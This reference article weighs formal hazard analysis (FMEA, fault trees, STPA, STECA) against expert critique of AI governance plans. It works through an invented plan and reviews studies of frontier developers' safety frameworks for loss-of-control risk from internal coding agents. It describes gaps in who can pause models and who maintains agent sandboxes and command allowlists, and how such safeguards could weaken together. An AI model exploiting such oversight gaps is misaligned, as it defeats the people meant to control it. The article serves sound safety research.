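# Does formal hazard analysis of AI governance plans find more than expert critique does?

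## What is being compared, and what would count as added insight?

Hazard analysis is a family of procedures that safety engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. The analyst goes through a description of the system part by part, or function by function, and asks the same set of questions about each. Aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have used these procedures for decades, while hospitals have been slower to adopt them. Some researchers now apply them to the laws, proposed treaties and company policies meant to keep advanced AI safe.

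People disagree about whether formal hazard analysis of governance plans is worth doing. Suppose a developer promises to halt any model that turns out to be dangerous. An analyst following a set procedure has to ask who orders the halt, what information that person receives, and what happens if the order comes an hour late. Supporters say that experts who only read the promise tend to skip these questions because they focus on the dangers they already have in mind. Fillingham argues in *Why failure-based thinking is not enough for AI safety* that the usual search for ways a model can fail misses some of the most consequential risks. Sceptics answer that any competent critic would have asked who gives the order, and that the procedure only tabulates concerns the critic already had.

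Some work by safety engineers supports the sceptics. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues attribute difficulties with two standard procedures to the quality of the imagination people bring to them. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) go further in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*. They write that their field lacks "an empirical basis" for preferring one way of managing safety over another, and they include hazard identification in that claim.

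### Plans and the ways of reviewing them

A governance plan is a written set of rules, duties and institutions meant to keep AI development safe. One example is California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is also a governance plan, on a smaller scale, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 in February 2026, is one such framework.

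Expert critique is review by knowledgeable people who follow no set procedure for what to examine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a similar method, expert consultation, in which specialists, users and affected communities offer their views on likely risks. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, for example, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) offer expert critique when they observe that many companies' frameworks focus more on what models can do than on how and where people deploy them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a less pure case, because its reviewers graded twelve developers against set criteria, which makes their review more like a hazard analysis. They found almost no processes for identifying new kinds of risk.

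In a scenario workshop, participants play out or discuss a possible course of events to see how well a plan would work. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has developed AI scenario exercises of this general kind, with outcomes ranging from gradual adoption to global catastrophe.

The fullest example of hazard analysis applied to AI governance is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026). They used SB 53, the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and other public documents to reconstruct how a typical developer oversees an AI coding agent used inside the company, then applied three formal methods to this reconstruction. Another example is *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), in which researchers mapped AI governance as a hierarchy of controllers with participants'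 help.

### Three methods and two theories of accidents

The process industries have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the late 1960s. Analysts list the parts or steps of a system, then build a table in which each row gives one way a part can fail, the causes, the effects, and the safeguards already in place. In a governance plan, the "parts" would be duties, such as a developer's duty to report incidents, and a row might describe the effects of a late report. FMEA is based on the theory that harm begins when a part fails, so a system with reliable parts is safe.

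A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Engineers have used fault trees since the Minuteman missile programme of the 1960s. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, gives the example of a water tank with two pumps, either of which can supply it alone. The tank runs short only if both pumps fail, and each pump has four possible causes of failure, any of which is enough. The analysis produces a list of the smallest combinations of causes that would leave the tank short, here 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. If the causes are independent and the engineer knows how often each occurs, the probability of a pair is the product of its two probabilities. Fault trees share FMEA's theory of accidents, in which failures join into chains and combinations.

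Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) rests on a different theory, an accident model called STAMP that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, published in 2004. The analyst starts with the losses that the people concerned refuse to accept, then draws a control structure, a map of controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive. The main output is a list of unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrong, mistimed, stopped too soon or kept up too long. The analyst also writes scenarios that explain how each one could happen.

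On this view, accidents come from inadequate control and can happen even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook on the method, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, so the software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The analysis can include regulators as well as sensors. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) interprets the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant as a case of inadequate control, in which the protective devices worked as designed but Dutch inspectors checked mainly that the company had the right documented procedures.

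That breadth explains why STPA appeals to people who study governance. Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees because a gradual loss of control over AI may have no clear triggering event, and against FMEA because it examines the failures of parts one at a time. STPA's theoretical appeal is still weak evidence about its results. Rae and colleagues object that STAMP has hardly changed since 2004, and that nobody has found a case where it and its rivals make different, testable predictions.

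Several related methods recur in the literature:

- Systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) is a relative of STPA for checking a written concept for missing controllers, duties and feedback.
- The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is a way to trace how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to harm without any failure.
- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to a process to find departures from its intended design.
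- The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a short group session guided by prompt words. Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012), in *Beyond FMEA*, put it forward as a more efficient alternative to FMEA, though guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence describes it as most often a supplement to more structured techniques.

### Five things "insight" could mean

The boldest claim for hazard analysis is that it found a weakness nobody had named. That claim has to specify who "nobody" includes, since a gap can be new to a developer's policy team but already known to every outside auditor. The workable unit of comparison is the added finding, a real weakness that is useful to know about and that appears in one review but not in the one it is compared with.

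A more modest claim is that formal hazard analysis makes a known worry specific enough to fix. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply the same British military equipment. One listed "human error", while the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals. People can worry about human error without a formal method, but the second list names specific problems to fix, such as manuals that an engineer can rewrite.

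Hazard analysis could also add insight by ranking weaknesses, which would give a better idea of which to deal with first. FMEA teams commonly score each failure for severity and likelihood. This is hard to do for AI governance at present. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank anything they found, because the operational data are not public and scores without data would give a false impression of precision.

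Coverage is evidence of what the reviewers examined, including the parts where they found nothing wrong. If a critic's memo doesn't mention incident reporting, the reader cannot tell whether the critic thought it was sound or didn't consider it. A finished FMEA table has a row for incident reporting, but only if the analysts included it in their list of parts. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning that catalogues of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness. The danger is false assurance, in which people become more confident in a plan because somebody analysed it, even though the plan is no safer.

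The remaining sense is a record that other people can check. In an STPA, each hazard includes a reference to the losses it could cause, so a later reader can trace the reasoning. Ziosi and colleagues want a risk register to document its scope, its assumptions, how risks were identified and every change between versions. Carlucci and colleagues concede that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different map and find different hazards, but they say the methods make such judgements "auditable".

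The criticism that hazard analysis only formalises known worries is about novelty. Even if it is correct, an analysis that found nothing new could still have broken "human error" into three repairable faults, or shown a regulator that nobody had examined the channel for whistleblowers, though it might have done neither. A lack of new findings therefore doesn't show that the exercise is worthless, but supporters who defend it for producing a checkable record still need some evidence that anyone checks it.

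### A fair test

Much of the published praise for STPA compares it with other formal methods, so it cannot settle whether STPA finds more than experts who are free to read a plan and argue about it. Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation STPA found all the scenarios found by older methods, such as fault trees and HAZOP, and many more.

A fair test would give two equally able groups the same governance plan and the same number of hours. One group would carry out a hazard analysis, and the other would criticise the plan however it liked. A judge who did not know which method produced each finding would then decide which findings were real and useful, and which of those only one group had found.

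Each condition rules out a rival explanation, and existing studies show that the conditions are easy to break. Leveson complains that comparisons of STPA with HAZOP often pit experienced HAZOP teams against STPA beginners, on very simple systems. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, matched their two groups of clinic staff by profession but gave the SWIFT group two hours and the group using a healthcare version of FMEA six. The two researchers who compared the resulting lists had attended both workshops, so they knew which list was which. At first they agreed only moderately about which risks matched (a kappa of 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Blinding would take some work, particularly with STPA, because its findings have a recognisable format and someone would first have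 to rewrite both lists in the same plain style.

Caseley and colleagues came close to the right design. Their two teams worked from the same user requirement, had analysts of similar standing, and spent 344 and 350 hours on the related tasks that the contractors recorded. A second safety auditor later repeated the comparison without seeing the first auditor's results. But both teams used HAZOP together with checklists and past experience, so the study measures differences between teams, not between methods. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared the recall, coverage and time of fault trees, FMEA and STPA, using 21 students trained in the methods at the University of Stuttgart, but it had no group working without a method. A test run today would also need to give free-form critics the same software as the hazard analysts, such as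 the language model that Carlucci and colleagues used to draft candidate scenarios for their STPA.

Even a good judge has no complete list of a plan's true weaknesses to check findings against. Caseley and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. If one team finds N₁ hazards, the other finds N₂, and N₁₂ appear on both lists, the estimated total is N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂. For example, if the teams find 20 and 30 hazards, with 15 in common, the estimate is 40, of which they have found 35 between them. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams tend to look for the same hazards, as they may in a small field whose experts read one another's work, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low.

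Comparing the lengths of the two lists would be much easier, but it would prove very little. FMEA generates rows for every part, so a plan with many clauses yields a long table regardless of its quality. Length also depends on how finely people divide the risks. In the study by Potts and colleagues, the SWIFT group recorded one risk, that a patient is unaware of an invitation, while the FMEA group recorded two, one for hospital invitations and one for community invitations. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, because a longer list is hard to review and makes it harder to notice what is missing. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where an experienced HAZOP team produced 436 actions before the plant opened but did not identify the valve cutoff that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

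## How does a hazard analysis produce a list of weaknesses in a governance plan?

An invented plan, much shorter than a real one, is enough to show how FMEA, fault trees and STPA each turn a text into a list of weaknesses. Under this plan, developers must test every new AI model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and an outside auditor checks the tests. If a test finds a dangerous capability, the developer must notify a regulator within 72 hours. The regulator can then order the developer to withdraw the model.

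### FMEA, one step at a time

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of a procedure lists its steps, rather than parts as it would for a machine. In *Guidance for Performing Failure Mode and Effects Analysis with Performance Improvement Projects*, which the US health agency CMS wrote for nursing homes, a team chooses a process and asks the people who work in it what does or could go wrong. The team then picks the problems that happen often or cause serious harm, changes the process to prevent them, and measures whether the change worked.

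The invented plan has five steps: the developer tests the model, the auditor checks the test, the developer notifies the regulator, the regulator orders a withdrawal, and the developer withdraws the model. Three rows of the table could look like this:

| Step | Failure | Effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests the model | The test misses a capability that the model has | Nobody notifies the regulator, and the model stays in use | The auditor may notice; otherwise the first sign is misuse |
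| Developer notifies the regulator | The notice arrives after the 72 hours | The model stays in use for longer | The regulator cannot tell, because it doesn't know when the 72 hours began |
| Developer withdraws the model | The developer shuts down its own service, but customers keep copies | The model stays in use beyond the developer's reach | Nobody has the job of checking |

The effect is much the same in every row, because almost any failure leaves the model in use. The detection column is more informative. To fill it in for the late notice, the team has to ask how the regulator would know that 72 hours had passed. The regulator wouldn't know, because only the developer knows when the model passed the test.

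One step can fail in several ways with different effects, and a team that wrote only "auditor fails" would miss the difference. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), gives the example of two amplifiers working side by side. If one goes dead, the other carries the signal, but a short circuit in either brings down the whole system. Similarly, if the invented auditor never turns up, the developer's own test result still stands, but if the auditor wrongly dismisses a correct result as a false alarm, the developer has a reason not to send the notice.

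A team might ask what would happen if someone omitted each step, took it late or got it wrong. Five steps would then give 15 rows. In the version of FMEA used in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, analysts score the chance of detection as well as the usual severity and likelihood, and calculate a risk priority number from all three. Hospitals that follow the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)* instead read a hazard score from a table and use a decision tree to judge how critical and how detectable the failure is. Both methods need data that an untried plan lacks.

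A simpler label, "single point weakness", requires no data. The US Department of Veterans Affairs defines it as a step whose failure would be enough to bring down the system or cause an adverse event. In the invented plan, notification is a single point weakness because the regulator has no other source of information.

FMEA considers failures one at a time, so the table leaves out combinations of failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn that the exercise is futile once it becomes mere form-filling, and sceptics make a similar criticism of hazard analysis of governance plans.

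### A fault tree, working backwards

A fault tree does handle combinations. Here the unwanted event, which engineers call the top event, is "dangerous model stays in use". According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, analysts define the top event wrongly surprisingly often, and can fix this by stating exactly what would count as the event occurring. Any dangerous model will stay in use for at least a few hours, so the definition needs a time limit. The plan sets a deadline only for the developer's notice, not for the regulator's order, so the analyst has to choose a limit, such as ten days after the test. The analyst therefore finds a gap in the plan before drawing the tree.

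From there the analyst works back one step at a time, looking only for the immediate causes of each event. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough. An AND gate means that all of them have to occur. In the tree for the invented plan, a letter marks each cause that the analyst does not break down further:

- A dangerous model is still in use after ten days (OR gate)
  - W: the developer receives an order but doesn't withdraw the model
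  - No order reaches the developer (OR gate)
    - R: the regulator knows about the capability but issues no order in time
    - The regulator doesn't know about the capability (OR gate)
      - N: the developer knows about it but sends no notice in time
      - The developer doesn't know about it (AND gate)
        - T: the developer's test misses the capability
        - A: the auditor doesn't find it either

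The tree assumes that the auditor reports to the developer, since the plan has no rule about who receives the auditor's findings.

Working in small steps helps the analyst avoid leaving things out. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of signals passed along a chain, which could equally be a corporate chain of command. An analyst who assumes that a signal is missing because its input was missing overlooks the possibility that someone received the input and didn't pass it on. In the invented plan, an analyst who jumped from "no order reaches the developer" to "the regulator doesn't know" would miss R, the regulator that knows but does not act.

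Engineers call the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event minimal cut sets. They find them by writing the tree as algebra, with + for OR and × for AND:

Top event = W + R + N + (T × A)

The minimal cut sets are therefore {W}, {R}, {N} and {T, A}. Three of the four contain a single cause, so the plan fails if the developer disobeys, the regulator hesitates or the developer keeps quiet. The fourth contains two causes because the test has a backup, and both must fail for the plan to fail that way.

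The same algebra shows the effect of a repair. If the auditor had to report directly to the regulator, the regulator would stay uninformed only when the developer sent no notice, whether through N or T, and the auditor found nothing, which is (N + T) × A, or (N × A) + (T × A). The developer's silence alone would no longer defeat the plan, because {N} would become {N, A}.

The pair {T, A} looks reassuring, since two organisations have to make a mistake. But suppose the auditor runs no tests and only reads the developer's test data. Let D be a flaw in those data: perhaps the developer tested the model with its safeguards switched on, so the dangerous capability never appeared. D causes the developer to miss the capability and causes the auditor to miss it too. If T′ and A′ stand for all the other reasons that each might miss it, then T = D + T′ and A = D + A′, and the AND gate becomes:

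T × A = (D + T′) × (D + A′) = D + (D × A′) + (T′ × D) + (T′ × A′) = D + (T′ × A′)

The two middle terms drop out because D is sufficient on its own. The single cause {D} can therefore produce a failure that seemed to require two causes, and the auditor offers no protection against D. *Fault Tree Analysis*, by Ruijters and Stoelinga, gives an engineering example with the same structure, in which a computer system has two redundant processors but one power supply. Losing the power supply stops both processors, so it appears under both branches of the AND gate.

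Suppose a developer's test misses one dangerous model in ten. If an auditor runs separate tests and independently misses one in ten, both will miss one in a hundred. If the auditor only rereads the developer's data, and flawed data are behind every miss, both will miss one in ten. Even a few shared causes can make joint failures much more common. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three redundant components that each fail once in a thousand times. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion times. If just 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, they will fail together once in 100,000 times, which is 10,000 times as often.

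Engineers have wrongly assumed that safeguards in real systems would fail independently. Leveson and Thomas write that the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had several means of controlling a blowout, but they could all fail in the same way. Before the Challenger disaster, tests had disproved the assumption that the space shuttle's O-ring seals would fail independently, but nobody had updated the database at the NASA centre where officials made the launch decision.

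The algebra only works if the analyst recognises a shared cause and gives it one name. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a single failure under two names will look like a double failure. This mistake is easy to make with a governance plan, where "incomplete test results" in the developer's section and "insufficient audit evidence" in the auditor's may refer to the same spreadsheet. The tree doesn't show where the auditor's data come from, so someone has to ask.

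Fault trees also cannot contain feedback loops, because a system would then appear among the causes of its own failure, so analysts have to cut them. Governance has many such loops. For example, if a developer sees that the regulator withdraws every model the regulator hears about, the developer may start testing less thoroughly, and the tree above cannot represent that effect.

### STPA, from losses to scenarios

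STPA covers feedback, but it starts by defining the losses. For the invented plan, the people concerned might choose two: people die or are injured because someone misused a model (L-1), and people lose a service they depend on (L-2).

The analyst then defines hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas use the example of a nuclear power plant. Its engineers cannot control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. In the same way, a regulator cannot control who wants to make a pathogen. The hazards for the plan are states that it could prevent:

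- H-1: A model with a dangerous capability is available to the public [L-1].
- H-2: A model that people depend on is unavailable without good reason [L-2].

The control structure has the regulator at the top, the developer below it and the model at the bottom. Downward arrows are control actions, in which the regulator orders a withdrawal and the developer withdraws the model. Upward arrows are feedback, in which test results go from the model to the developer and the notice goes from the developer to the regulator. Drawing the diagram exposes two gaps, because it is unclear who receives the auditor's findings and the regulator gets no feedback on whether the developer obeyed the order. Leveson and Thomas say that flaws like these can become "painfully obvious" from the diagram alone. Analysts have used STECA to look for such gaps in real safety frameworks.

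The next step is to put four questions to each control action: what if the controller doesn't take it, does take it, mistimes it, or gets its duration wrong? The answers are the unsafe control actions:

| Question | Regulator orders withdrawal | Developer withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken | The regulator issues no order while a dangerous model is in use [H-1] | The developer does not withdraw the model after receiving an order [H-1] |
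| Taken | The regulator issues an order when the test result was a false alarm [H-2] | The developer withdraws the model when its customers will switch to an older one with the same capability [H-1] |
| Mistimed | The regulator issues the order after customers have downloaded copies [H-1] | The developer withdraws the model before hospitals that depend on it can switch [H-2] |
| Wrong duration | The regulator keeps the order in force after the developer has removed the capability [H-2] | The developer ends the withdrawal before anyone has retested the model [H-1] |

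Each entry has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the circumstances and the hazard. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of error "provably complete", but that applies only to the types. The analyst has to supply the circumstances, and someone who did not know that hospitals used the model would leave out the entry that depends on this.

To prevent the problem in the entry about keeping the order in force, someone must be able to lift the order, but the plan gives nobody that authority. The analyst would add "lift the order" as a third control action and ask the same four questions about it. One answer might be that the regulator lifts the order based on a retest by the developer, which brings back the problem of shared data.

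The causal scenarios come last, and Leveson and Thomas supply headings for them. For the entry "the regulator issues no order while a dangerous model is in use", they could produce the following:

- The controller fails: the regulator's only specialist is on leave.
- The controller has a bad decision rule: the regulator requires two positive results, and the developer ran the test once.
- Another controller interferes: a minister tells the regulator to wait.
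- The feedback is wrong: the developer tested the model with its safeguards on, so the notice understates the danger.
- The controller misreads correct feedback: the regulator takes a highly technical notice for a routine one.
- The feedback comes late: the developer starts counting the 72 hours when its managers confirm the result, and they take three weeks to confirm it.
- The feedback doesn't exist: customers connect the model to new tools after its release and it gains a dangerous capability, but the plan requires no further test.

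Leveson and Thomas want analysts to go beyond a list of isolated causes like this and write full scenarios, because considering factors one at a time amounts to doing an FMEA. A fuller scenario for the late notice would include what the regulator believes in the meantime. While the developer's managers confirm the result, the regulator hears nothing and concludes that the model is safe. It cannot tell whether a silent developer has a safe model or is still deciding what to report.

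The list of prompts grows quickly. Each control action starts with four questions. If each question yields one unsafe control action, checking all four against the seven headings above adds 28 prompts. Four more cover correct orders that never arrive, arrive garbled, get no response from the developer, or get the wrong response. That makes 36 prompts for each control action and 72 for the two in the plan. Adding the power to lift the order as a third control action brings the total to 108. If security is a concern, the analyst also asks how an adversary could bring about each scenario, which seems wise when a developer has a motive to hide its results. Existing safeguards don't shorten the list, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which they may not work.

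### What the prompts add

An hour of ordinary discussion would have produced much of this output. A competent critic would point out that the auditor relies on the developer's data, that the developer might keep quiet, that the regulator may lack the staff or the nerve to act, and that nobody can recall a model that customers have already downloaded. These are also the most serious weaknesses in the plan. The fault tree makes the objection about the auditor more precise, but the critic could have seen the problem without it.

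Other weaknesses are easier to overlook because most of them are omissions, and the analyst found each one by answering a particular prompt. When asked about duration, the analyst discovered that nobody can lift the order. The analyst noticed that the regulator has no deadline when putting a time limit on the top event. Asking how a withdrawal could itself be dangerous led the analyst to the older model, which has the same capability.

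Much of the rest is trivial, such as an order getting lost in the post or a specialist being on leave. Some findings also appear more than once, as the late notice does in a row of the FMEA table, event N of the fault tree and a scenario in the STPA. Someone has to read all of this and discard most of it.

The sorting depends on the imagined critic's expertise. A lawyer used to injunctions would probably ask within minutes who can lift the order, while a machine learning engineer might never think of it. An invented example also cannot show that the prompts work, because whoever invents the plan can leave gaps that the prompts will expose.

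Even on a real organisation, the method's findings can be hard to separate from what people already knew. Leveson and Thomas recommend that analysts first interview staff and managers about what is going wrong, then check the control structure against the answers. Some of the output is therefore expert critique that the analysts collected beforehand. They say they have found STPA much more effective at identifying risks than brainstorming by experienced employees, but they give no figures.

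### Where judgement enters

Carlucci and colleagues concede that other analysts would find different hazards, and the same is true of the invented plan, partly because analysts can draw the system boundary differently. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and suggest including whatever its designers have some control over. An analyst who includes only the developer, the auditor and the regulator leaves out the minister who tells the regulator to wait and the legislature that sets its budget. The analyst still has to make assumptions about what lies outside the boundary. Teikari gives the example of analysts who assume, "rather unwisely", that a nuclear power plant will always have external power. The equivalent here would be to assume that the regulator will always have enough staff.

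The level of detail matters just as much. If the analyst stops at "the auditor doesn't find it either", the analysis misses the flaw in the shared data, and the plan seems to have a real second check. Going one level deeper reveals the flaw and shows that the plan has no such check. Going deeper still would add causes such as typing errors and broken laptops. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts more often go too deep than not deep enough, and advise stopping at the depth where dependencies between parts become visible. That advice is sensible, but the analyst has to suspect a dependency to know where to look for it.

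The analyst also decides who counts as a controller. For Leveson and Thomas, control involves authority and purposeful decisions, not just the ability to trigger a response. A pilot's declaration of an emergency is feedback, even though it obliges air traffic control to react. By the same reasoning, the developer's notice is feedback even though the regulator acts on it. The auditor is harder to classify. On the map above, the auditor only supplies information, so the four questions never apply to the auditor's work. If the auditor could refuse to approve a release, that would be a control action and would add another 36 prompts.

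Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference, because a missing control action that the analyst has mislabelled as feedback will turn up later as missing feedback. That holds only for people and organisations in the control structure. The cloud company that hosts the invented developer's model could also switch the model off, perhaps faster than the developer would. Neither the plan nor the control structure includes the company, so none of the 108 prompts concerns it.

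## Have hazard analyses of AI governance found anything that critics had not?

Unlike an invented plan, the safety frameworks of the large AI developers have many published critics, so a reader can compare a hazard analysis of the frameworks with earlier criticism. Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA, the method that looks for missing controllers, duties and feedback, to those frameworks in June 2026. By then researchers, campaigners and rating organisations had been criticising them for well over a year.

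### How the analysts turned policies into a table

Engineers use STECA on a concept of operations, an early document that describes who will run a system, what they can do and what information they will receive. AI developers do not publish one, so the analysts wrote one for a typical developer, using the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, company risk reports, SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. They left out bills that had not become law, because these impose no duties.

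The analysts drew up a table of 21 control relationships from this text. Each row lists a controller, an action, the thing the controller acts on, and the feedback the controller receives about it. They then used STECA to check whether each control loop was complete, whether somebody held each safety duty, and whether the controllers coordinated. Where the sources gave no answer, they wrote "absent" and counted that as a finding. But if a practice was so common in the industry that nobody would take the sources' silence to mean it was missing, they assumed it existed and asked only who ran it and who checked it.

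Five of the rows concern decisions by senior management or reports to the regulator:

| Controller | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Assess and manage catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and write the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires | Absent |
| Executive safety officer | Make scaling decisions, including whether to authorise or restrict the scope of deployment | Absent |
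| Executive safety officer | Authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit | Absent |
| Absent | Pause, restrict or reroute use of a model if confidence in it drops | Absent |
| Absent | Report safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | The incident itself |

In a second pass, the analysts looked for other evidence on each requirement, such as monitoring research and whistleblower accounts, and labelled the requirement evidenced, violated or unknown. The main findings come from the first pass.

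### About fifty gaps and three patterns

The first pass found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents describe day-to-day safeguards in some detail, so most findings about them were questions of quantity, such as whether people can review code as fast as AI agents change it. The documents contain much less about who sets policy and who coordinates. Three patterns stood out.

The analysts found no one named to maintain the policy on what the company's own AI system may access, to assess catastrophic risk and write the quarterly summaries, to pause or restrict a model, or to report incidents to the regulator. They consider the risk assessment and the summaries especially important because the law requires both, and outsiders would expect to be able to verify them. The same law requires incident reporting, although the analysts do not single it out.

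The analysts could not find who writes the rules that four automated safeguards enforce, or who would notice if those rules had loosened over the years. The safeguards are access control, a list of commands that AI agents may run without asking, tests that flag changes to security-relevant code, and sandboxes that limit what an agent can reach. Code reviewers probably wouldn't notice gradual loosening, because they judge one change at a time.

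In the remaining pattern, a named officer can expand deployment by letting staff use a model before a full audit, but the analysts found no named officer who can reduce deployment.

These nine patterns overlap, so there are closer to seven distinct findings. The lack of power to cut deployment back is the same gap as the lack of anyone to pause or restrict a model. The lack of an owner for the model's access policy is very close to the lack of an author for the rules that access control enforces.

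The asymmetry is doubtful even on the analysts' own evidence, because in their table the executive safety officer can restrict the scope of deployment as well as authorise it. They may have meant only that nobody can recall a model once staff are using it. But OpenAI's framework seems to provide for that too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a clause under which the board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". The board has no row in the STECA table, although the analysts mention board oversight in the concept they wrote.

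The feedback column has a similar problem. It lists no information reaching the executive safety officer, yet the same reviewers describe reports on a model's capabilities that OpenAI's staff must send to a Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leaders. Merging three frameworks into one typical developer seems to have removed details that would have closed some of the gaps.

Carlucci and colleagues also applied two other methods to the same imaginary company. Using STPA, they drew a control structure with three controllers (the safety and security staff, the software engineers and the AI agent) and identified eight hazards. In one scenario they highlight, an order to stop an agent arrives too late, either because the company's decision procedure is slow or because a warning is waiting in a queue.

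The analysts used FRAM to look for harm that could build up even while everyone does an acceptable job. The people who set permissions, review requirements and alert thresholds influence all the other safeguards. If they relax each rule a little under the same pressure to get work done, the safeguards weaken together over months and stop backing one another up, much like the two processors that shared a power supply. The analysts inferred this from how the functions depend on one another and have not observed it happening.

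All of these findings come from public documents, and a company may well have someone who reports incidents without saying so publicly. The analysts say they are describing the published structure, not internal practice, and they don't claim to describe any particular company.

The more serious limit is that these studies did not compare hazard analysis with expert review, so they cannot show which finds more. They compared it with the testing of AI models and concluded that testing would not have produced their findings. That is surely correct, but it is weak evidence for hazard analysis, since no test of a model's abilities could reveal who reports incidents.

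### Earlier uses of STPA on AI

Two earlier projects looked more closely at real systems or at general causes, but only touched on governance. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a Dutch system that would warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian insulin system that would learn each patient's dose, and tools that generate images from text. Unlike the STECA analysts, they could talk to people who worked on such systems. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. For the image tools, they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

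The clearest governance finding from Rismani and colleagues concerns the image tools. An analyst responsible for AI ethics gives safety requirements to product managers, who pass them on to data scientists, but the analyst gets no feedback on whether the data meet the requirements. The researchers suggest that somebody may need to approve the quality of the data. In the sepsis case, they noticed that a hospital could change who is in control without changing the software, by requiring doctors to act on the alerts instead of treating them as advice.

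Neither finding is much evidence about whether STPA beats expert critique. The lead author checked the hazards against published literature and with experts, which helps confirm that they are plausible. But a hazard confirmed because it was already in the literature can't count as a new finding. The authors again compare STPA with narrower technical checks, such as an accuracy audit of the sepsis model that ignores how doctors use it.

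*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) contains a table of prompts for people who run systems that include AI. Each prompt links a part of the control loop to a feature of AI that could disrupt it. For instance, the people in control may have inadequate safety rules because AI develops faster than regulation, governments disagree about acceptable risk, or nobody feels responsible for setting the rules. Fillingham, a co-author, later worked on the STECA study.

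These complaints are familiar to anyone who follows AI policy. The table attaches each one to a particular point in the loop, where an analyst working through a system will come across it. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their prompts with any other method, and they left out the layers of management and regulation above the operator. They cite Mylius (2025) as evidence that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

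### What critics had already published

Critics had raised the subject of the STECA study, companies' internal use of AI systems, before the study examined it, so the choice of subject was not itself a product of hazard analysis. In January 2025, the evaluation organisation METR objected in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that developers' policies concentrated on testing models before public release. Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argued that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that build them.

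The findings need a closer comparison. The tally below is this reference's own, and it is incomplete. It draws mainly on three critiques from before June 2026:

- *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the work of reviewers from the organisation SaferAI, who used 65 criteria.
- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) contains an expert panel's grades for eight companies.
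- Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how SB 53 and three other laws and bills deal with AI systems that companies use internally.

"Already stated" means a critic made essentially the same complaint about the same duty. "Partly stated" means a critic found a different fault with that duty or noticed only part of the problem. A general complaint that responsibilities are unclear does not count, because it would match almost every row.

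| STECA finding | Verdict | Closest earlier criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named to pause or restrict a model | Already stated | SaferAI's reviewers: it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto on actions such as pausing development |
| Nobody named to assess catastrophic risk and write the quarterly summaries | Partly stated | Kwon and Casper: regulators get summaries without the underlying test data, and SB 53 has no independent verification |
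| Nobody named to report incidents | Partly stated | Kwon and Casper: SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline but has no independent verification |
| A named power to expand deployment but none to cut it back | Partly stated | SaferAI's reviewers: OpenAI promises to halt development but does not address withdrawing a model already in use |
| Nobody named to maintain the policy on what the model may access | Not found | None |
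| Nobody named as author of the rules that four automated safeguards enforce | Not found | None |

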